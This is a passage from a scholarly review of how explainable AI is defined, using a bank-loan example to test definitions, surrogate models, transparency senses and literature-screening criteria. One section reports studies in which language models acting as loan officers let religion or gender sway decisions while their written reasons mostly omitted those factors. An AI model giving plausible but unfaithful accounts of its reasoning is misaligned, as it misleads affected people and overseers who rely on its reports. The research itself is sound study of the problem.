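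Palacio and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by starting from facts about a model that nobody disputes, such as the value of a weight. They define explanation as the process of describing such facts to help a person understand something related to them, and interpretation as assigning meaning to that description. With a heatmap, computing and colouring the pixels is the explanation, while reading a bright patch on a chicken's beak as a sign that the model has detected the beak is the interpretation. This separates the two terms but only partly removes the circularity, because the definition of explanation still relies on the word "understand". The definition also affects screening, because they call it verification, not explanation, when only another machine uses the output.

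Another option is to leave understanding out of the definition. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts that the philosopher Carl Hempel did this by restricting scientific explanation to logical inference. On his view, if the bank's rule and the facts about the applicant together imply a refusal, they explain it, whether or not she can follow the explanation. However, this definition omits the audience, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wanted to add.

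A reviewer's most useful reply is to tie understanding to something a person can do. Leue and colleagues do this by counting someone as understanding a thing if they have at least one of a set of related abilities. For example, a researcher could ask the applicant what the bank would decide if she paid off 3,000 of her debts. If she understands the scoring rule, she will answer that her debts would fall below a third of her income, her score would drop to three and she would get the loan. Philosophers have not agreed on what understanding is, but screeners only need a test that two people will apply in the same way.

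### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

People can also feel that they understand a false explanation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. The problem is acute with language models because they write fluent reasons for their own answers. If a bank used one to decide on loans, every applicant could receive a clear, courteous explanation that was false.

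Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether such reasons mention what influences the decision. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, writing out their reasoning before approving or rejecting each one. Another language model read a small sample of the applications and proposed features that might matter, such as religion or the tone of the writing. For each feature, the researchers generated two versions of an application that differed, as far as possible, only in that feature. They counted a feature as an unspoken influence if the decision flipped between versions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the model cited the feature in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

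In one case, the researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to applications given to Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had flipped. In a pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender.

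These effects are small, and all seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The edited versions may also have differed in more than the intended feature, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for this reason. If a model's decisions vary between runs, some of the flips behind the 12.4% happened by chance, and in those cases the model was right not to cite religion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar concern about existing tests, because language models can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs. The overall tilt towards one religious group is harder to attribute to chance, and most of the stated reasons don't mention it.

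Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking a different question. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

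gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

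Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain, originally 30% to 36%, fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model guessing at the reasons.

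The two results are compatible. An explanation that correctly cites income and debt can help an observer predict most decisions and still omit a small preference for one religion. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations like this one, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for omissions.

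There is less evidence on unsound reasons. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose between options and state what was missing from one they had rejected, such as a date of death. Rastogi then compared the effect of supplying the missing fact with that of supplying an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When only one of the two switched the model's choice to the rejected option, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. This result came from three open models, and a run with three others did not confirm it, perhaps for lack of data.

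### Whether a definition should require truth

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition does not require an explanation to be true, although earlier in the same survey they associate explainability with an interface that is both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy of the decision maker. Miller goes further and allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the goal is to win a person's trust. However, he separates explanation from justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. On that distinction, the reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 gave might be acceptable justifications but poor explanations.

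Leue and colleagues respond by revising the definition to require "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. A bank could prove a simple counterfactual correct by changing the income, running the network again and checking whether the decision changes. It is hard to see how anyone could currently prove that a language model's account of its own reasons is correct.

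The XAI 2.0 manifesto describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether an explanation must be true to provide understanding. Some hold that it must, others accept distorted or even false accounts, and a middle group tolerates some false details. A surrogate that matches the bank's network for 94% of applicants would fail the strictest view but could satisfy the others.

A true explanation can also be inadequate. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank correctly tells her that she would get the loan with a balance of $14,000, so she saves for two years and applies again. But the bank's statement held only for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000. If the model is complicated, being two years older or having saved slightly more could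 lead to another refusal. They propose issuing a card with the explanation, listing which changes leave the advice valid and which do not.

Requiring explanations to be true makes sense for lenders, and the American rules do this by limiting the reasons in a refusal notice to factors that the lender's system actually scored. But it would be a mistake for a reviewer to make truth an inclusion criterion, because that would exclude the studies that found models' explanations to be false or incomplete, and the explanations in the remaining papers would look more reliable than they are. It is better to include anything offered as an explanation and record its faithfulness during extraction.

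### The eight test works

The verdicts below are based on Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, except that one system may explain another, as Leue and colleagues allow. A work counts as explainable AI if it produces explanations of a system or tests explanations that a system has given.

| Work | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature attribution for a classifier | In | It yields details about a particular output. Miller would call this attribution, and not necessarily explanation. |
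| 2. Short scoring rule | Unclear | People can follow the rule, but it may not "produce" reasons. |
| 3. MYCIN | In | The program answers a physician's WHY. |
| 4. Planner that explains its plan | In | The answers cover why it did not do something else, which is a contrastive question. |
| 5. Circuit analysis of a language model | Unclear | The account comes from researchers, not from a system. |
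| 6. User study of a recommender | In | Users receive reasons for a recommendation. |
| 7. Legal analysis of a right to explanation | Out | No system explains anything. |
| 8. Language model that gives its own reasons | In | The model states reasons. Under Leue and colleagues' revised definition it would be out. |

The circuit analysis counts as explainable AI under Palacio and colleagues' definition, because the researchers describe facts about the model's components in a way that helps people understand the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' wording excludes it, because the details must come from the AI itself and GPT-2 small provided none.

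The scoring rule is harder to classify. When a person applies it to a prisoner's record, the points show exactly how the prediction came about, and one could fairly call them the reasons. But by the same argument, any sufficiently simple model would qualify, even if its developers never meant to explain anything. A reviewer who accepts this argument should state in the criterion that a readable model counts as its own explanation, because two screeners working from the word "produces" could reasonably disagree.

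## Recognising definitions based on opening the black box

A definition belongs to this family if it requires a system to reveal more of how it reaches its outputs. Typical phrases are "black box", "inner workings" and "make transparent". A counterfactual explanation does not satisfy these definitions, because it leaves the model's logic hidden. Authors who use these definitions disagree about how much must be visible, who must be able to see it, and whether imitating a black box with a second model counts as opening it.

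### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, informally described transparency as the opposite of being a black box and distinguished three senses of it. In the strictest sense, simulatability, a person can use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The refused applicant can do this with the short scoring rule, but nobody could do it with a network of many thousands of weights.

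A model's size matters more here than its type. Suppose the bank used a decision tree, which sorts applicants by their answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. If each applicant answers ten questions, the tree can have 1,024 (2¹⁰) end points. An applicant could follow her own path in a minute, but she couldn't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and one on the work needed for a single prediction. He also denies that trees, rule lists and linear models (which add up weighted inputs) are interpretable by nature, since a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

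A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A scoring rule with 400 lines would not be simulatable, but a line that adds a point for each missed payment would still make sense by itself. The network's inputs, such as income, are easy to understand, but its weights are not. A three-line rule could also fail this test if one line added two points for a high value of "factor 17", an unexplained number the bank bought from a data broker.

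Even readable weights need careful interpretation, because they depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton points out that a model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the point for a new job might disappear if the bank added applicants' ages to its data, because young people are more likely to have new jobs.

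Lipton's third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. He writes that for linear models, we can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. The credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a linear method, and gave interpretability as a reason. A bank that did the same could expect the same records to produce the same weights each time, but it has no such guarantee for its neural network. The scoring rule might not be algorithmically transparent either, if the bank's staff chose the points by trial and error. By Lipton's account, people lack all three kinds of transparency, so a loan officer is a black box even if they can readily give reasons for a refusal.

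Later authors have changed the third sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, and gives the example of a model that finds the most similar past case and copies its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* draws on Lipton's framework, but describes algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A network with published weights fails Lipton's condition but arguably meets this one, because anyone can check each multiplication.

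Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat Lipton's senses of transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, since an applicant could easily calculate her score from a rule containing "factor 17" without knowing what the factor means. If two papers call a model algorithmically transparent, a reviewer should check whether the term refers to the model's training or its predictions in each paper.

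### Hidden from whom

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Her main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and leaves judges to allow for it themselves, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Publishing the model would let them see what it leaves out, whereas publishing a model that is too complicated to comprehend would help very little. Where the law requires disclosure, a company can comply without anyone being able to understand what it discloses.

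*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on a person's knowledge and mental capacity. A small decision tree is clear to someone who can read the diagram and knows what the features mean. As the tree grows, people become unable to reason about it, even though every branch remains visible. A program could then do some of the reasoning, for example by finding a neighbouring end point with the opposite decision and telling a rejected applicant which question separated her from approval.

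Visible models can mislead people too. Sokol and Flach report research by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical expertise wrongly assumed that a decision tree's first question was about the most important feature.

This complicates screening, because a rule that admits papers about "black boxes" needs to specify whose view counts.

### Rival orderings of the words

Authors also disagree about how explainability, interpretability and transparency are related. Some, including Miller, use explainability and interpretability as synonyms. Others treat explainability as the broader term. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide it into interpretability and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They consider an explanation interpretable if it is clear (giving a single rationale that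 stays similar for similar cases) and compact. The explanation has fidelity if it is true to the model and contains enough information to compute the output for any input. In their view, a system is explainable if its model is interpretable in itself or comes with an explanation that is interpretable and faithful.

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, also treat explainability as the more general concept. For them, something is interpretable if a person or machine can assign meaning to it, and explainable if it yields details or reasons that give that person or machine something more interpretable to work with. They don't make fidelity a separate condition, so their definition sets no minimum for how closely a surrogate must match the original. They also found that authors use "transparency" both for a low-level property of a model and for a broad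 concept covering explainability and interpretability.

Rudin almost treats "explainable" and "interpretable" as opposites. She uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain a black box, and "interpretable" machine learning to mean using a model whose form makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. She recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

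DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which more accurate models were less explainable. Rudin objects that the chart had no scales and was not based on data. Her claim that simple models usually perform as well as complex ones is strongest for structured records with meaningful features, such as loan applications. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She would also call surrogate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

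Sokol and Flach relate the terms differently:

explainability = reasoning(transparency | background knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". Sokol and Flach argue that transparent information about a model leads to understanding when someone reasons about it using what they already know. The applicant who reads the scoring rule has to know what counts as a missed payment and work out which points she could lose. A loan officer or a program could do that reasoning for her. Sokol and Flach add that a person can simulate a process without understanding it, as the applicant would if she added up her points correctly without knowing why debts mattered.

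The table shows what each ordering implies for the bank's two models.

| Ordering | Scoring rule | Network with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Interpretable and therefore explainable | Both or neither, depending on the author |
| Explainability requires interpretability and fidelity | Explainable | Explainable only if the surrogate is faithful |
| Explainable and interpretable as opposites | Interpretable | "Explainable", but the surrogate is only a summary |
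| Reasoning applied to transparent information | Explainable to people who can reason about it | Explainable to people who gain understanding from the surrogate |

These differences affect how reviewers can search the literature. Markus and colleagues decided against a systematic review because they felt the varied and ill-defined terminology prevented a focused search. Rudin notes that many papers on interpretable machine learning have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in their titles, so a title filter like Altukhi and Pradhan's would miss them.

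### A narrow definition and its dilemma

Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI (XAI) as a recent subfield that explains the behaviour of black-box models using "a second approximate model or variable importance measure". A surrogate is an example of such a model, and feature attribution is an example of such a measure. Under the five codes, XAI is a field, its object is the behaviour of a black box, its audience is domain experts and ordinary users, and its purpose is partly trust. The definition gives no criterion for success. They call their definitions provisional and acknowledge broader conceptions of XAI.

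They would keep attribution tools for developers, grouping them with decision trees and mechanistic interpretability under the name "model-centered interpretability". They mainly object to presenting the results to users as explanations of decisions. An attribution chart would therefore count as XAI when the bank sent it to an applicant, but as model analysis when an engineer used it to find a fault. A reviewer who followed them would have to screen papers by audience and purpose as well as by method.

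Rudin anticipated the central argument of Afroogh and colleagues when she wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She reasoned that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Afroogh and colleagues turn this into a formal dilemma. They consider a second model, M₂, complete if every part of the black box, M₁, has a counterpart in M₂ that represents its mechanism in sufficient detail. They consider M₂ faithful if the two models' internal processes closely match.

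They argue that if M₂ is complete and faithful, both models are interpretable and the second is superfluous. If it isn't, the relationship between the models is opaque, so the bank needs a third model to explain it. Either the third model succeeds, which makes the arrangement unnecessary, or it fails and the bank needs a fourth, and so on. They conclude that XAI must either eliminate itself or never finish, and compare this with Russell's paradox in set theory.

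The first half of the dilemma lacks a premise, because a faithful second model makes the first one interpretable only if people can understand the second. An exact copy of the bank's network, for example, would be complete and faithful but just as hard to read as the original.

Real conversions have the same problem. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are at zero, the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) uses this to prove that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has a decision tree that behaves exactly like it. The tree's branches establish which units are active, and each end point holds a weighted sum. But a network with only 20 units has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of active and inactive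 units, and the paper acknowledges that finding and storing all the parts of the tree is a challenge.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks that choose among a fixed set of actions into decision trees. The size of these trees grows polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer, whereas earlier exact methods could produce exponential growth. Using the trees, a computer could verify a controller's behaviour up to 21 times faster in one simulated task and twice as fast in another. But each branch tests a weighted combination of the inputs, so a loan applicant would struggle to read such a tree even if it reproduced the lender's network exactly.

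### When matching outputs are enough

There is also a reply for cases in which people can read the second model. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) took ensembles of decision trees, which vote on each case, and looked for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the ensemble for every possible input. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and even checking that a tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard. Their algorithm still found optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest, and these trees were typically simpler than the ensembles.

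If a bank replaced such an ensemble with a single small tree that always gave the same output, an applicant could use the tree to predict the ensemble's decision in any circumstances. But the ensemble's internal process, including how its trees voted, would be no easier to read. Vidal and colleagues call such a tree faithful, whereas Afroogh and colleagues would not, because they require matching processes. So whether the dilemma applies depends on which kind of faithfulness an applicant needs.

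The single tree can be large. In the worst case, its depth equals the sum of the original trees' depths, so ten trees of depth three could produce one of depth 30. Vidal and colleagues say trees usually reach this bound only in specially constructed cases, but *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) warns that a tree built to mirror an ensemble can grow too large for people to interpret.

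Part of Rudin's argument is still good advice. If the bank has a readable tree that always makes the same decisions as the ensemble, it can stop using the ensemble. But this doesn't make explanation contradictory, because the bank needed a method to find the tree. Under Afroogh and colleagues' own glossary, a model can be a black box temporarily and become interpretable later. A method that makes a model interpretable has succeeded, even if nobody needs the method afterwards.

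The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because an incomplete explanation does not always need another explanation. The bank can measure how often its surrogate agrees with the network without explaining how the two are related. It needs to know more only if it wants to claim that they reach their decisions in the same way. The comparison with Russell's paradox is also loose. Russell derived a contradiction from the idea of a set containing every set that is not a member of itself, but a series of models can continue forever without contradiction, and the bank can stop whenever it knows enough.

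The dilemma also does not cover everything in Afroogh and colleagues' definition. Attribution scores summarise a model's behaviour without trying to reproduce its calculations, so it is hardly a contradiction that they leave much out. The better case against them is empirical. Afroogh and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods produced visually similar explanations even after randomising the model's parameters. An explanation that barely changes when the model does cannot reveal much about what the model has learned.

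### What an agreement rate leaves out

A high rate of agreement can mislead even a bank that cares only about outputs. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 loan applications, or 95%. The network approved 800 applicants and refused 200. If the 50 disagreements are spread evenly, 10 fall among the refusals, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 190 of the 200 refused applicants, which is again 95%.

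But if all 50 errors fall among the 200 refusals, the surrogate agrees with the network on only 150 of them, or 75%. It approves the other 50 people, so it cannot explain why the network refused them. The explanations are then worst for the people most likely to ask for them, even though overall agreement is still 95%. A surrogate that approved everybody would agree with the network 80% of the time while getting every refusal wrong. Reviewers should therefore look for agreement rates for each type of decision.

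Errors may well cluster in this way. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the boundary between two decisions, where cases are least obvious. An applicant who narrowly missed approval is one such case.

Rudin argues that if a surrogate is wrong a tenth of the time, people can trust neither its explanations nor the black box. This is too strong when the two models' outputs differ, because the bank can run both on each application and withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. Her argument is stronger when the outputs match but the models reach them for different reasons. She describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model's predictions fairly accurately and give people a false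 reason for them.

Rudin thinks something similar happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history. If a model agrees with the bank's network, the bank can learn from it which applicants the network refuses, but not whether the network discriminates by using a particular fact about them.

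### The eight test works

The table applies two definitions. Under the broad one, a work counts as XAI if it makes some of a system's hidden process visible to someone who could not otherwise follow it, or tests whether an explanation does this. The narrow one is Afroogh and colleagues' definition, again including studies that test such explanations.

| Work | Broad | Narrow | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
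| 1. Feature attribution for a classifier | In | In | It traces an output back to parts of an image, and is a measure of importance. |
| 2. Short scoring rule | Unclear | Out | It replaces a black box instead of opening one, and needs no second model. |
| 3. MYCIN | In | Out | A physician sees the rule in use, but the program displays its own rules, not an approximation. |
| 4. Planner that explains its plan | Unclear | Out | An answer can compare two plans without showing how the program searched for them. |
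| 5. Circuit analysis of a language model | In | Out | It reveals internal components, which the narrow definition assigns to model analysis. |
| 6. User study of a recommender | Unclear | Unclear | An explanation may support a recommendation without revealing how the system made it, and need not use a second model. |
| 7. Legal analysis of a right to explanation | Out | Out | It neither opens a system nor tests an explanation of one. |
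| 8. Language model that gives its own reasons | In | Unclear | The study tests whether stated reasons reveal what influenced the answer, but the model explains itself. |

Counting attribution methods as explainable AI under the broad definition is generous. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a picture of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A reviewer who required an explanation to show the model's process, and not just where the important inputs are, could reasonably mark attribution work as unclear.

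The last work shows an inconsistency in the narrow definition. Afroogh and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues' findings as evidence that XAI fails, but a language model writing out its own reasons involves neither a second model nor a measure of importance. Their glossary lists such self-explanations separately. A reviewer who applied the definition literally would exclude some of the evidence that Afroogh and colleagues use to criticise the field.

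## Deciding whether explainable AI is a branch of machine learning

Many authors who write about black boxes have trained models in mind, and some confine XAI to machine learning in their definitions. These definitions exclude programs whose rules a person wrote, however hard the programs are to follow.

A definition that limits XAI to machine learning usually does so through what it says XAI explains, not the field it places XAI in, so the limit is easy to miss. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls XAI "a relatively new subfield of AI" that aims to explain predictions from complex machine-learning models. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) calls it "a subfield of AI interested in making ML models more interpretable" without making them perform worse on new data. Both place XAI within AI as a whole, but neither leaves room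 for AI that doesn't learn, so in practice they make XAI a branch of machine learning. More recently, *Towards Myocardial Infarction Diagnosis* (2026), on detecting heart attacks, calls XAI a "subdiscipline" that helps reveal how machine-learning models reach decisions.

A small change in a definition's wording can change whether it places explainable AI within machine learning. *Explainable AI for Bipolar Disorder Diagnosis Using Hjorth Parameters* calls XAI "a branch of AI" that makes the decisions of "AI models" transparent. MYCIN, a rule-based system, could qualify under that definition, although the techniques listed after it, such as feature attribution and surrogate models, suggest that the writers also had trained models in mind.

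A definition can also treat machine learning as the means of explaining. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, quotes a 2017 statement that DARPA's programme aimed to create "a suite of machine learning techniques", and *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (2024) gives much the same objective for XAI in general. This limits the method of explanation rather than the system being explained. If the bank fitted a surrogate to a lending program that its staff had written by hand, it would be using machine learning to explain a system that did not use it. If the bank inserted its network's most important inputs into prepared sentences, it would be explaining a trained model without using machine learning to produce the explanation. Reviewers should record which limit an author intends.

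Authors who treat XAI as a branch of machine learning tend to adopt that field's habits. They study trained models, mainly produce new methods, and publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

### Where interpretable machine learning belongs

Even authors who agree on trained models disagree about the bank's scoring rule. Work on such rules belongs to interpretable machine learning, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) calls "a subset of XAI". Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that the field "is not a subset of XAI".

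Part of their case is historical. They date the term XAI to about 2016, but van Lent and colleagues used it in 2004. They also trace the field of XAI to work on approximating black boxes, but trace interpretable machine learning to expert systems and early decision trees. Expert systems such as MYCIN are an odd ancestor for a kind of machine learning, because people wrote their rules.

Their technical argument is better. In interpretable machine learning, the training program looks for the model f that minimises

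average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f)

The loss measures f's errors on past records, the penalty might be the number of lines in a rule, and C sets how much each line adds to the score. The program picks the rule with the lowest score. Suppose a three-line rule is wrong about 12% of past loans and a ten-line rule about 11%. With C at 0.005, the short rule scores 0.12 + 0.015 = 0.135 and the long one 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, so the program picks the short one. With C at 0.001, the short rule scores 0.123 and the long one 0.120, so it picks the long one. The formula doesn't involve an existing black box, whereas a surrogate needs one to imitate. Rudin and colleagues add that an approximation can be expected to lose accuracy, but a program choosing among many roughly equally good models need not lose any.

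The two kinds of research therefore differ, but one name could still cover both. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines explaining an AI system's decision and creating interpretable systems as separate areas. The introduction to Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning treats them as a single field with two names.

XAI can also be classed as part of interpretability research, rather than the reverse, if it means post-hoc explanation. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions, including a passage in which Lipton names transparency and post-hoc explanation as two routes to interpretability. Zschech and colleagues themselves describe interpretable models as a "contrasting paradigm" to post-hoc XAI.

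Citations and model names don't reliably show whether a paper counts interpretable models as XAI. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) separates XAI from interpretable models and cites Barredo Arrieta and colleagues for the distinction, but their survey of XAI covers both. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) uses "explainable" mostly for post-hoc techniques, but its list of interpretable models includes "explainable neural networks" and "explainable boosting machines".

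### What the machine-learning conferences publish

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) measured what this branch of research produces. They argue that researchers have developed methods before deciding what explanations are for, and should now prioritize definitions, evaluation and use.

They searched the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then judged whether each paper primarily claimed to study the explainability of machine-learning models. This left 617 papers, and Gemini answered 20 yes-or-no questions about them. The text gives the period as 2023 and 2024, although the breakdown by conference has ICLR 2024 and 2025. The main results were:

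| What the paper claims | Share |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete use, shown by experiment | 76% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31% of papers. It uses features that a person might name, such as stripes in an image, to describe how a model works. Mechanistic interpretability followed with 19% and feature attribution with 18%. Only 16% of papers studied models other than neural networks. These percentages are unweighted averages over six conference editions, so a small edition counts as much as a large one.

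Moshkovitz and colleagues define XAI as post-hoc explanation and contrast it with interpretable models. They included "interpretable" and "interpretability" as search terms because many people who analyse finished models, especially in mechanistic interpretability, use those words. But the wider search also brought in work that their definition excludes. Gemini classed 25% of papers as primarily about post-hoc explanations of black boxes and 50% as primarily about models that are interpretable by construction.

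Those two figures seem to come from a larger pool than the rest. For ICML 2023, the printed fractions fit 52 papers, of which 14 were post-hoc, while the fractions for the other 18 questions fit 38 papers. Even if all 14 were among the 38, they would make up only 37%. Gemini may also have undercounted post-hoc papers, because a paper on a model's circuits might not be presented as a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

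A reviewer therefore shouldn't quote the results as facts about post-hoc XAI. If a quarter of the papers are post-hoc and 11% of all papers give a formal definition, the share of post-hoc papers that give one could be anywhere from zero to 44%.

### How far to trust the coding

To check Gemini's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question and answered the questions themselves. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so few checks, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 70% to 96%. Gemini gave more than 12,000 answers in all. The 25 checks average about one for each of the 20 questions, which is too few to establish its accuracy on any particular question.

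Errors matter most for rare features. If Gemini mislabeled 12% of papers without a formal definition as having one, the measured share would be 12% even if no paper had one. The reported 11% could therefore consist largely of mistakes, or it could be too low if Gemini missed real definitions. The finding about new methods is more reliable. If Gemini mislabeled 12% of the papers with a new method and 12% of those without, a reported 77% would mean a true share of about 86%.

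The share of papers proposing new methods was between 75% and 80% at every edition. In a further check of 2025 papers, it was 77% at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 66% at ACL, a language processing conference. This consistency is only mildly reassuring, because using the same protocol would tend to produce the same mistakes everywhere. Gemini also recorded only the claims made in papers, so a faithfulness test could be counted even if it was done badly.

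The coding is good enough to support the claim that most of these papers propose methods and few formally define what a method should achieve, but it isn't good enough to support a comparison between 11% and 17%.

### Nine people left out

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and applied their definition more strictly there. The main results cover 34 of the 43 respondents, leaving out nine who had used only interpretable models. Someone who had used only scoring rules would therefore be left out of the main results, even though the survey of papers could include a paper about scoring rules.

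Of the 34 respondents, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Even so, 26 said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Most respondents were academics, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, as acknowledged in the published survey.

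They had a fair reason for leaving out the nine, who had no experience of the post-hoc methods that many of the questions were about. But leaving them out lowered the share reporting significant help from 51% to 44%. Seven of the nine said that their models had helped significantly, and the other two said moderately. Nine people are too few to prove that interpretable models work better, but the change in the share shows that a survey's results can depend on how explainable AI is defined.

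### Explaining systems that do not learn

Both surveys concern machine learning, so they omit much older and current research on explanation. Čyras and colleagues complain that overviews of XAI mostly ignore machine reasoning, the part of AI in which programs draw conclusions from explicitly represented knowledge.

Their main example is a mobile network run by four programs. A trained model predicts that delays will soon exceed the permitted 25 milliseconds. A rule-based program looks for the cause, perhaps a congested port on a router. A constraint solver, which searches for a solution that meets a list of requirements, looks for a new route, and a planner works out the steps for switching to it. Only the first program learns, so a reviewer who included only work on trained models would find ways to explain the prediction but not the network's response to it.

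The other three programs need different kinds of explanation. The rule-based program can show the facts and rules that were necessary and sufficient to establish the cause, and the planner can compare its plan with the alternatives. A constraint solver may have to explain why it found no solution. Suppose the new route must avoid the congested port, use at most three links and stay under 25 milliseconds, and the only route that avoids the port has four links and takes 20 milliseconds. The solver can report that avoiding the port conflicts with the limit on links, and that allowing a fourth link would resolve the conflict. The operator doesn't need to change the limit on delay, because the four-link route already meets it.

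Čyras and colleagues also discuss argumentation, in which a program sets out and weighs the reasons for and against a conclusion. They argue that working with readable symbols is not enough to make a system explainable. Early expert systems showed the rules behind a decision but little about their goals or general strategy. Developers later made systems show their problem-solving strategy, and then tried to take account of what the user already knew. Researchers now want similar things from explanations of neural networks, and a definition limited to trained models leaves out the earlier attempts to provide them.

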